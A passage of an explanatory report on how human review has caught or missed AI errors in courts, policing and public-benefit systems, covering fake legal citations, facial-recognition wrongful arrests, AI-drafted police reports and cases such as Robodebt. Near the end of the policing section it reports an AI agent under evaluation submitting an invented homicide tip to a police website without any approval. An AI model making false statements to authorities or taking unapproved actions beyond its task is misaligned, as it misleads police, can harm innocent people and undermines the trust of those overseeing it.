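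Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find several of the cases. The court couldn't find them either and ordered copies. LoDuca then filed what appeared to be excerpts from the opinions, but ChatGPT had written those too. One of the two lawyers admitted using ChatGPT on 25 May 2023, more than two months after Avianca's warning.

In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. According to Steptoe's *Judge Castel Sanctions Lawyers Who Submitted Fake Cases Generated by ChatGPT*, Castel would not have sanctioned them if they had confessed immediately. The fine was therefore mainly for misleading the court, not for failing to check ChatGPT's output.

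The case also shows how easily a fake decision can spread. The lawyers defending Schwartz and the firm listed three of the fakes in their own brief, though Castel accepted that this was an innocent mistake, which they promptly corrected.

### What lawyers have to check

LawNext's *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (2023) reports that Castel saw nothing improper in using AI, but wrote that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role". The main rule in federal civil cases is Rule 11. Anyone who signs a filing, including a person representing themselves, certifies after a reasonable inquiry that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. If an opponent asks for sanctions, the signer can avoid them by withdrawing the filing within 21 days.

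The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) applies existing professional duties to generative AI (GAI). It is advisory, but state regulators can draw on it. Lawyers must understand what a tool can and can't do, protect clients' confidential information, and correct false statements they have made to a court. Managers must set clear policies for their firms. The checking required "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", according to a passage quoted by Vaquill, a legal data company. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts may not have to read every contract it summarises.

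These duties are stricter in one respect than the laws on human oversight. The EU's AI Act requires a reviewer to have the right training and authority, but a judge can look at the result. If a cited case doesn't exist, the lawyer's qualifications are no defence, because a reasonable inquiry would have included looking it up. The duty is the same whatever AI companies say in their terms about legal advice.

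### What Charlotin's database can show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has kept a public record of these cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*, since spring 2025. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

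Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. In Vaquill's count of the American entries on 12 October, 885 of 1,492 cases (59 per cent) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39 per cent) involved lawyers. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate British collection, which includes suspected and disputed cases. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), he attributes 64 per cent of the entries to people without a lawyer and 18 per cent to lawyers or their firms. The rest are mixed or unclear.

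These shares don't show that lawyers are more careful, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group made. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) notes that the total, then 719, might be "just a drop in the ocean" of American litigation. Charlotin similarly told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered".

The database also can't show what share of errors lawyers catch, because it includes an error only if the lawyer missed it and a court later discussed it. It leaves out fake cases that lawyers delete before filing and those that nobody notices. Charlotin told NPR (2025) that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had found. Researchers could run a random sample of court filings through a citation checker to estimate how many invented citations go unnoticed, but this would miss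 real cases that the filings misdescribe.

The database does show that the problem affects lawyers as well as amateurs and involves more than one product. Most American entries involving lawyers don't identify the AI tool. Among the 117 that do, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers.

### Who was supposed to check?

In many of these cases, the person who signed the filing had relied on someone else to get it right. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales considered two such failures. In the first, a barrister cited five non-existent cases in a homeless man's claim against a council. The solicitors who instructed her did not catch them, but the council's lawyers did. Her side initially dismissed the problem as minor citation errors. She denied using AI to write the document, but the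 court did not accept her explanation.

In the second case, a solicitor relied on legal research that his client had done with AI tools. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 didn't exist, and the judge noticed. The High Court referred the lawyers in both cases to their regulators. It added that written guidance on AI was not enough and that leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical steps to make lawyers follow it.

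Two American federal judges had similar failures in their own offices that summer. Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew an opinion that contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order that named people who weren't parties to the case and misquoted a state law. Lawyers for one of the parties found the errors in each case. The judges later told the US Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT for Neals's opinion, that a law clerk had used Perplexity for Wingate's order, and that both drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Such errors are more serious than most errors by lawyers because a judge's order takes effect and other courts may rely on it.

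The most serious cases of 2026 mostly follow the same pattern:

- In June, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers for six months over briefs in a deportation case. They had not checked citations supplied by unlicensed brief writers, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*. The Board of Immigration Appeals then suspended one of them from its own courts in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026).
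- In September, New Mexico's highest court fined a defence lawyer $5,000 and held him in contempt over a murder appeal. His brief contained police testimony and witnesses that ChatGPT had invented, as Scarcella (2026), in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, reports. Anyone who compared the brief with the trial record would have found that these witnesses never testified.
- In November, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had cited four non-existent cases against the city of Cleveland. The city caught them. When the court asked for copies, she sent 1,395 pages of other cases, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). The suspension was also for neglecting clients and other misconduct.

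An English prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court, apparently after an AI answer appeared in an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). She may not have meant to use AI. A habit of opening every cited case would prevent this kind of error, but a firm's rules about approved AI tools would do little to stop it.

Lawyers also misplace their trust in software. State Farm's outside lawyers admitted that eight filings contained non-existent cases. The lawyer who used the AI thought that it was connected to Westlaw, a standard legal database, and that it checked citations itself. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* reports that she was mistaken. Her mistake differs from automation bias because she was wrong about what the tool did. A clear label saying that nobody had verified the citations might have corrected her.

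A federal judge in Delaware found fake legal authorities in a brief and decided that three lawyers had broken professional rules, but fined only two of them. The third was local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute and still accepted responsibility, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Sparing the local counsel a fine seems fair given how little time there was to check the brief, but the case also shows how a second signature can make a filing look more thoroughly reviewed than it was.

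In these examples, opponents and judges caught what the lawyers had missed, but that doesn't prove they are better at checking, because the database contains only errors that somebody caught after filing. Review by an opponent also works only when there is an opponent with the time and skill to do it. If a landlord's lawyer cites a fake case against a tenant who has no lawyer, the judge may be the only person likely to look it up.

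### Finding the case is only the first step

A citation can fail in ways that take much longer to check than a fake case name. Hicks, who works for the non-profit Free Law Project, sets out what catches each type of error:

| Error | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A free citation search |
| The case is real but doesn't support the point | Reading the case |
| A later court has overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treat a decision |
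| The argument gives away something the client needed | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Lawyers have sometimes failed to fully correct an error even after someone pointed it out. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, decided in Delaware on 13 November 2026, a lawyer learned that quotations in his brief didn't appear in the cases he cited. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of those cases. His firm had rules on AI use and had trained over 200 staff, and he led its AI subcommittee. The court fined him $2,500 but did not punish the firm.

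In the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases were supposed to support. The court called this a cover-up. Penalties and fees came to about $110,000, the largest amount for an American lawyer in Vaquill's count. Masnick (2026) describes lawyers for an anti-pornography group whose corrected brief contained more fake cases.

### Tests of the tools

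Companies that sell legal research tools tried to solve the problem with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model finds relevant documents in a database of real cases and then writes an answer from them. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024. They found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, which cites the version of the study published in 2025.

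Those figures are mainly of historical interest because the companies have since changed their products. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that didn't support it, so the figures don't mean that up to a third of the cited cases were fake. A real case that doesn't support the answer may be harder to catch than an invented one, since a lawyer who follows the link finds a genuine decision. Doctors had the same difficulty with wrong advice that seemed to have a source.

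In an April 2026 case before the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from Westlaw. The court warned that errors remain possible "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", Vaquill reports.

A more recent study, Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. Early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 did significantly worse than some of its predecessors, inventing 6.57 per cent of its citations.

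That is about 10 citations per document. If each citation had an independent 6.57 per cent chance of being fake, about half of such documents would contain at least one fake. The real share is probably lower because fakes are likely to cluster in the same documents. But a lawyer who spot-checks two or three citations would often miss a fake. The researchers add that newer models cite more cases, and more obscure ones, which makes a full check slower. The 6.57 per cent figure isn't a current error rate for lawyers' work, because OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.1 and a paid tool with access to a legal database should do better.

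Hicks describes a 2026 test of whole briefs by Harvey, a company that sells legal AI. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A citation search would not reveal that a brief had given up the client's best argument.

### Have sanctions changed behaviour?

At first they seem to have had little effect. The programmer Simon Willison had expected the publicity around Mata to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he called that assumption naive. Vaquill found 4 American cases involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by 12 October. Much of the increase must reflect greater use of AI, and some probably reflects Charlotin's more systematic search from 2025. Nobody can tell whether the typical user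 became more careful without knowing how many lawyers used AI.

The worldwide quarterly count has begun to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. The latest figures will probably rise, though. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the fourth quarter's 117, so Charlotin is evidently still adding older decisions. Courts also often rule months after a filing, so the fall may reflect changes in what people filed in 2025.

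Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves would be one way to test this. Better tools should reduce errors in both groups. The threat of suspension should affect only lawyers, but courts have also fined self-represented people, at least 24 of them in the United States by early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. If cases fell much faster among lawyers, that would suggest that sanctions or firms' own rules were working, but the quarterly totals don't separate the two groups.

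Penalties are uneven and often small. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 158 had a dollar amount, with a median of $3,000, and 116 were marked as having a professional sanction. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a case in which most of a panel of the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit only urged care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for an "astonishing number" of bad citations. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion.

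If a lawyer who charges $300 an hour needs an hour to check every citation in a brief, skipping the check saves $300. A $3,000 fine outweighs that saving only if the lawyer expects a more than one in ten chance of paying it. For most lawyers, possible damage to their reputation is probably a stronger deterrent, and a suspension costs far more than a fine. Some courts now seem to rely on these heavier penalties. In 2026, a British tribunal banned a foreign lawyer for repeatedly failing to verify AI-assisted work (Dino, 2026, *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*).

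Courts also reduce penalties for lawyers who own up. The Ninth Circuit said it might have been more lenient with the immigration lawyers if they had disclosed their AI use and apologised when they tried to correct the brief. An Ontario tribunal suspended a lawyer after finding that she had lied about using ChatGPT (Mach, 2026, *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer's license after finding she lied*). This approach gives lawyers a good reason to admit an error quickly, which limits the harm to the other side, but it does less to make them check before they file.

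Some courts are trying to prevent errors by making lawyers confirm their citations before filing. UNC Law Library cites a new state court rule requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The accuracy requirement is important because if lawyers respond to sanctions only by running their briefs through a citation search, fake cases could almost disappear from Charlotin's database while courts continue to receive false descriptions of real cases.

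## How has human review fared in policing?

A suspect can rarely dispute an AI error before the arrest, so the police have to catch it themselves. In court, the opposing lawyer has a reason to look up a doubtful citation and can usually do so before the judge rules. Anthropic bars police from using Claude to suggest whom to arrest, but other companies sell software that identifies suspects, writes reports and looks for guns.

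### How a search produces lookalikes

Face recognition software turns a picture of a suspect, often a still from a security camera, into a set of numbers. It compares them with the numbers for every photo in a gallery, such as a state's driving licence photos, and returns the most similar faces in order. Unless the operator sets a minimum similarity score, the software always returns a top candidate, even if the suspect isn't in the gallery.

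Suppose the software gives a high score to one in a million pairs of photos that show different people. A search of 50,000 arrest photos will then return a high-scoring stranger about one time in 20, and a search of 5 million licence photos will return five on average. If the thief is also in the licence gallery, the detective gets about six high-scoring candidates, and the thief may not rank first if the picture is blurred. If the thief isn't in the gallery because their licence is from another state, the detective gets about five candidates, all of them innocent.

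A larger gallery is more likely to include the thief, but it also contains more lookalikes, who will tend to fool both the software and a detective.

### "Only a lead"

Police forces commonly treat a facial recognition match as a lead, which officers must back up with other evidence before they arrest anyone. The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to result from a false match. In January 2020, police arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours (Open Casebook, *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit*). The software had wrongly picked out his licence photo in a search for a man who stole from a watch store in 2018 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*).

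A magistrate had approved the arrest warrant, so someone outside the police had reviewed the case. But Williams's lawsuit alleged that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the application. It also alleged that Detroit had no face recognition policy at the time and had not trained its officers in the dangers of misusing the technology, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit* by the ACLU, the civil liberties organisation that represented Williams.

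Detroit settled in June 2024. It paid Williams $300,000 and accepted new rules, which Bloomberg Law's *Facial Recognition Use Limited by Detroit Cops Due to Settlement* (2024) and ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy* describe:

- Police may not arrest anyone based only on a search result, or on a photo lineup held directly after one.
- They may not hold a lineup based only on a search result. They first need independent and reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime.
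- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. These terms are much easier to enforce than a general instruction to treat matches as leads, because a supervisor can check the case file for the independent evidence. The audit is also valuable because it covers matches that officers accepted.

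Other forces have continued to arrest people based on a match. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) investigated eight wrongful arrests, seven of them of Black people. Police had failed to check alibis in six cases and to collect key evidence in five. They ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three and contradictory evidence in two, according to Fortune (2025). Some officers called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

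The reporters looked at arrests already known to be wrong, so these figures can't show how often police skip such checks in general. They do suggest that many of the errors were fairly easy to catch. These officers mostly failed to do routine detective work, unlike a radiologist who studies a scan carefully and still misses a tumour.

In June 2026, a man in Florida sued over an arrest linked to facial recognition. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* describes the arrest as one of over a dozen linked to the technology in recent years. In September, a Tennessee woman who had spent six months in jail also sued. She alleges that police in North Dakota treated a match as probable cause, the level of suspicion that American law requires for an arrest, without any corroborating evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee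 woman*). *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) attributes wrongful arrests in Jacksonville, Florida, to the same mistake.

The case of Alain Vizcay Osorio is the clearest test of the lead-only rule because, according to his complaint, the police department that arrested him did not allow face recognition to establish a suspect's identity on its own. A detective in Florence, Kentucky, identified Osorio as a suspect in a cheque fraud, and police jailed him in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. The policy seems to have protected him no better than Williams, who was arrested by a department without one.

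In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also found that, at this stage, the detective did not have qualified immunity, which often protects American officials from being sued personally. Osorio still has to prove his allegations, but if other courts agree with the ruling, officers who ignore the lead-only rule could be held accountable in court as well as by their own department.

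### Why a witness is not an independent check

Detectives sometimes try to confirm a facial recognition match by showing a witness the person's photo among photos of other people, known as fillers. This is not an independent check, because the software has already chosen a face that resembles the offender's. The fillers usually look less like the offender, so the witness tends to choose the match. The ACLU of Georgia attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups tainted in this way.

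A lineup may add little evidence of guilt when face recognition supplied the suspect. Suppose, for illustration, that a detective thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the suspect is guilty, and that a witness would pick the real offender 80 per cent of the time. If the police found the suspect through a fingerprint, an innocent suspect would look no more like the offender than the fillers do, so the witness might pick that suspect only 10 per cent of the time. An identification would then raise the chance of guilt to about 89 per cent. If face recognition supplied the suspect, the witness might pick an innocent lookalike 60 per cent of the time, and an identification would raise the chance of guilt only to about 57 per cent. The witness might sound equally sure in both cases.

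In other cases, the only confirmation came from an officer who compared the two pictures, and the ACLU of Georgia argues that the software's result had influenced the officer too. The EU's requirement for two people to confirm a biometric match has the same weakness if both only compare the faces.

### The case for the software

Police have a good argument for using face recognition to generate leads. A detective with a picture of a thief and no name can't look through 5 million licence photos by hand, and the software can produce a shortlist in seconds. If the detective investigates properly, a false match wastes some time but doesn't put anyone in jail. The Detroit settlement allows police to use the software this way.

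How much it helps is harder to establish. A list of solved cases isn't enough, because police would have solved some of them anyway. A count of known wrongful arrests isn't enough either. It probably understates the harm, since some people never learn that software picked them out, and a dozen cases would be a much higher rate in a thousand searches than in a million. Forces would need to publish how many searches they run, how many lead to an arrest, and how many of those arrests turn out to be wrong.

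The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tests how well face recognition algorithms match photos, so *Arrested by AI*, the Online Journalism Awards entry for the Post's investigation, goes too far when it refers to "zero scientific testing" of the tools' reliability. But the institute's tests don't measure how often a detective with a grainy still and a list of candidates arrests the right person.

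### Reports drafted from body-camera audio

Police also use AI to draft reports. Draft One, sold by the police equipment company Axon, uses a version of OpenAI's technology to turn audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report. Truleo sells a similar product called Field Notes. Prosecutors use police reports to decide on charges, and officers may rely on them to refresh their memory before testifying months later.

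The officer has to read and correct the draft, and remains responsible for the complete report, according to Police Magazine's *Axon's Report Generator* (2024). Because the software works from sound, the officer must add anything nobody mentioned aloud, such as a bruise or a knife on the table. The officer also needs to check that the draft attributes each statement to the right person.

Supporters say the software can capture speech that the officer didn't notice or doesn't remember, according to the COPS Office, part of the US Justice Department. This could make reports more complete, but it also makes the officer's review less reliable, because officers can't check a remark from memory if they never heard it. Unless they play the recording, they may sign as their own account something they know only from the draft.

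Police departments mainly want the software to save time. In Fort Collins, Colorado, reports averaged eight minutes with Draft One and 23 minutes without it, according to KQED. Police in Campbell, California, said it saved them about 50 hours in the first month. These comparisons are weak evidence because officers may have used the software for simpler incidents.

A preregistered randomised trial provides better evidence. *No Man's Hand* (2024) compared police report writing with and without Draft One and found that the software did not make it faster. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, came to a similar view after a three-month trial and dropped the software. Their deputy chief said that reviewing the drafts reduced the time saved, according to EFF, a digital rights group.

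The Anchorage experience suggests a reason to be wary of large time savings. Careful review is slow, so a department whose officers finish reports in a third of the usual time should check whether they are still reading the reports properly.

There is less evidence about accuracy. In Axon's own study, 24 outside experts rated 120 narratives without knowing whether Draft One had helped to write them. Each expert rated ten narratives, and each narrative got two ratings. Blinding the experts was a good precaution, but a well-written narrative can still contain a false statement. As with clinical notes, researchers would have to compare the draft, the signed report and the recording to measure how many errors officers catch.

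Axon originally designed Draft One not to save its draft once the officer had copied the text into the report. Without the draft, a defence lawyer could not tell whether the officer or the software had introduced a false statement in a signed report.

A 2025 California law, SB 524, requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage it drew on. The report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed it and that the facts are correct. Utah's 2025 law also requires disclosure, and the author must certify that they checked the report for accuracy, but agencies don't have to keep the draft. A signature alone can't prove that an officer read the report closely. California's approach is stronger because an auditor can compare the AI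 draft with the report the officer signed.

### West Midlands Police and a match that never took place

Officers can also bring AI errors into their work through an ordinary search. In October 2025, West Midlands Police advised a safety group in Birmingham about a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 16 October the group decided that visiting fans should get no tickets. The decision caused a political row, and the police wrote a longer report for a new meeting on 24 October.

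The report mentioned a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United on 9 November 2023 that never took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) attributes the error to a Microsoft Copilot search, based on the account of someone at the force who called it "an AI hallucination". Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, listed eight inaccuracies in the report. Most of the others concerned disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in 2024.

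| What the police report stated | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| 5,000 officers were on duty in Amsterdam | Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw a Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver |

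Several people missed the error about the West Ham match, which anyone could have checked in a minute. A senior commander prepared the report, and the force's leadership approved it. Some of the material never went through the force's intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report. The force had a process for validating information but didn't use it for every claim in the report, which the safety group planned to rely on.

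The group didn't provide much of a check either. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that the group's members didn't challenge the police enough, even though the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. They accepted the police's recommendation on so little evidence that they had to ask for more justification afterwards.

Senior officers then gave Parliament the wrong explanation. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the committee in December that the error came from "social media scraping". In January he said the force did not use AI and the match had come from a Google search. He corrected this in a letter a few days later. The committee found that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that officers had not initially told Guildford about it. It concluded that he did not intend to mislead MPs, but criticised him for not looking into the source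 of the claim after they asked about it.

The false match can't have caused the original ban, because it first appeared in the report a week later. Other AI errors may have contributed. The committee found that a commander's letter to the group on 10 October already contained questionable claims about Amsterdam, some from an AI search. Cooke found that officers didn't repeat the letter's errors when they briefed the group on 16 October, although the commanders would have had them in mind. The police also had real intelligence about planned protests and threats to Maccabi fans from local people. On this evidence, Copilot probably strengthened a case the police were already making.

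Cooke blamed confirmation bias, which Recchia and colleagues also suspected in people who judge a language model's answers. Officers who expected trouble from Maccabi fans had little reason to doubt a claim that supported this view. Some of the errors came from people. Guildford admitted that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption". Banning Copilot would therefore have removed only some of the false claims, whereas checking each claim against the official Dutch reports would have caught most of them.

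### The school alert that staff cancelled

In Baltimore County, Maryland, reviewers caught an AI error quickly, but police still drew their guns on a teenager. The county's schools use Omnilert, a system that checks footage from more than 7,000 cameras for firearms. Trained staff in the school safety department review the image behind each alert and notify the police if they confirm it. If they cancel the alert, nothing further is meant to happen, according to East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun*.

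One evening in October 2025, Omnilert flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been holding an empty Doritos bag outside Kenwood High School. According to school district records cited by Particle News, the alert came at 7.04 pm, staff had cancelled it by 7.06, the principal reported it at 7.17, and police arrived at about 7.23. Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that armed officers made Allen kneel, handcuffed him and searched him.

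Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun* reports that local police became involved because the principal, Kate Smith, didn't know about the cancellation. An alert could therefore reach the police by a route that bypassed the reviewers' decision. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the reviewers knew enough to recognise the mistake but lacked the causal power to prevent its effects.

Accounts differ on why the software made the mistake. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it. Maryland's inspector general for education found that his hand movement, not the bag, had looked like a threat. The inspector general found no bias in the system but called for more training with it, The Baltimore Banner reports.

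Training staff to interpret images wouldn't have helped Allen, because the reviewers had interpreted the image of him correctly. The school district also clarified what principals and school police officers should do about alerts outside school hours, which addresses the failure more directly. Having the software automatically send each cancellation to everyone who had received the alert would be safer still. A principal who missed the cancellation could also check the alert's status before calling the police.

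The district and Omnilert both said the system had worked as designed. This is fair if "the system" means the software and its reviewers, since the design allows for false alarms that staff cancel within two minutes. But the district was also responsible for how its principals handled alerts, and that part failed.

### A false tip from an AI agent

Police may also receive false information from an AI system that nobody asked to contact them. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page with a tip form for an unsolved murder. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, though the page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

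Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Nobody had to approve the tip before Claude sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic published its account in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

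Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police had not known about the tip until then, and they found it among the spam when they searched the website's records. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

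## How has human review fared in credit, insurance and public benefits?

Benefits agencies, insurers and lenders make thousands of decisions, so a reviewer may have only seconds for each one. Most of the systems behind the known failures are older than today's language models, and some only apply fixed rules, so these failures are evidence about human review, not about the accuracy of current AI.

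### Michigan's fraud accusations

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a program called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment benefit claims. In many cases the program made the accusation and set the penalty by itself. In others it flagged the claim and passed it to an investigator. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later rechecked both groups and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

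| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings rechecked | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |

The often-quoted 93 per cent error rate comes from an earlier check of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.

Fraud findings that had been through an investigator were about half as likely to be wrong, but 44 per cent of them were still wrong, which is a terrible rate for accusations of fraud. The difference may not be due to the investigators, because Michigan didn't assign cases to the two groups at random and may have sent investigators the stronger ones. The figures also leave out everyone the investigators cleared.

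The published figures are consistent with the investigators having caught most of the program's errors or none of them. If 85 per cent of the program's flags were wrong in both groups, the investigators must have cleared at least 86 per cent of the wrongly flagged people they reviewed to bring the share down to 44 per cent. If only 44 per cent of the flags they reviewed were wrong to begin with, they might not have caught any errors.

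Most of the people whose fraud findings the state reversed had been overpaid but hadn't meant to cheat. An investigator can't judge intent from a wage record, so a proper check would have required asking the claimant. The record could also be incomplete. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes a data-import fault that often led the program to accuse people without all the information it needed.

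Since August 2015, only trained staff have decided whether a claimant committed fraud. That takes time, and the agency later built up a backlog. In December 2022 it had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments in nearly 80 per cent of them, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. Some of those claimants were presumably honest people waiting for money they needed.

### Robodebt

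Australia removed a human check from its search for benefit overpayments. From 2015 to 2019, the scheme known as Robodebt compared people's benefit records with their tax records. The government had matched such data before, but Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* identifies the lack of human oversight as the difference. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, lists the scheme's first version as a "Manual Intervention Process", followed by an online one.

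People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, but Robodebt divided their annual income by 26. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job and then claims benefits. She earned A$2,000 a fortnight while working and nothing afterwards, but the average is A$1,000 a fortnight all year, so she appears to have hidden income while on benefits.

Anyone who looked at her payslips would have seen this. But under Robodebt, she had to find the payslips herself and submit them online, possibly years later. For some periods the letters didn't include a phone number, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The temporary staff the department hired to handle enquiries lacked the expertise.

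The government claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It stopped relying solely on averages in November 2019, and in 2020 it cancelled every debt based even partly on them.

Putting an official back in the process would not necessarily have fixed Robodebt. The method broke the law, and an official told to accept averaged income would have approved the same debts. The official would have needed permission to get the real fortnightly figures and to drop the debt if they were unavailable. Someone also needed the power to stop the scheme, which the government continued for almost three years after heavy public criticism in 2016. The Robodebt royal commission recommended a body to monitor automated decisions across government, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for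 automated decision-making review body*.

### Officials who didn't know why they had the file

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications on several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authority automatically approved applications with low scores and sent the highest-scoring ones for review by an official, who could label the applicant a fraudster.

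Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains why this review protected people poorly. The official received no information about why an application had a high score. The authority suspended payments as soon as the model selected someone, so a family could fall behind on rent before anyone opened its file. It also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the officials lacked epistemic access, and the pressure to recover money gave them a motive other than making the correct decision.

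The official's label could then trigger a blanket rule. If the authority wanted more than €3,000 back from a supposed fraudster, it assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments.

Amnesty blames the benefits policy and the officials as well as the model. The authority could demand a year's benefits back over a missing signature, so even a well-informed official could have ruined a family by applying the policy strictly. Officials also discriminated without using the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality.

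The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. A parliamentary inquiry warned that the same thing could happen again, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

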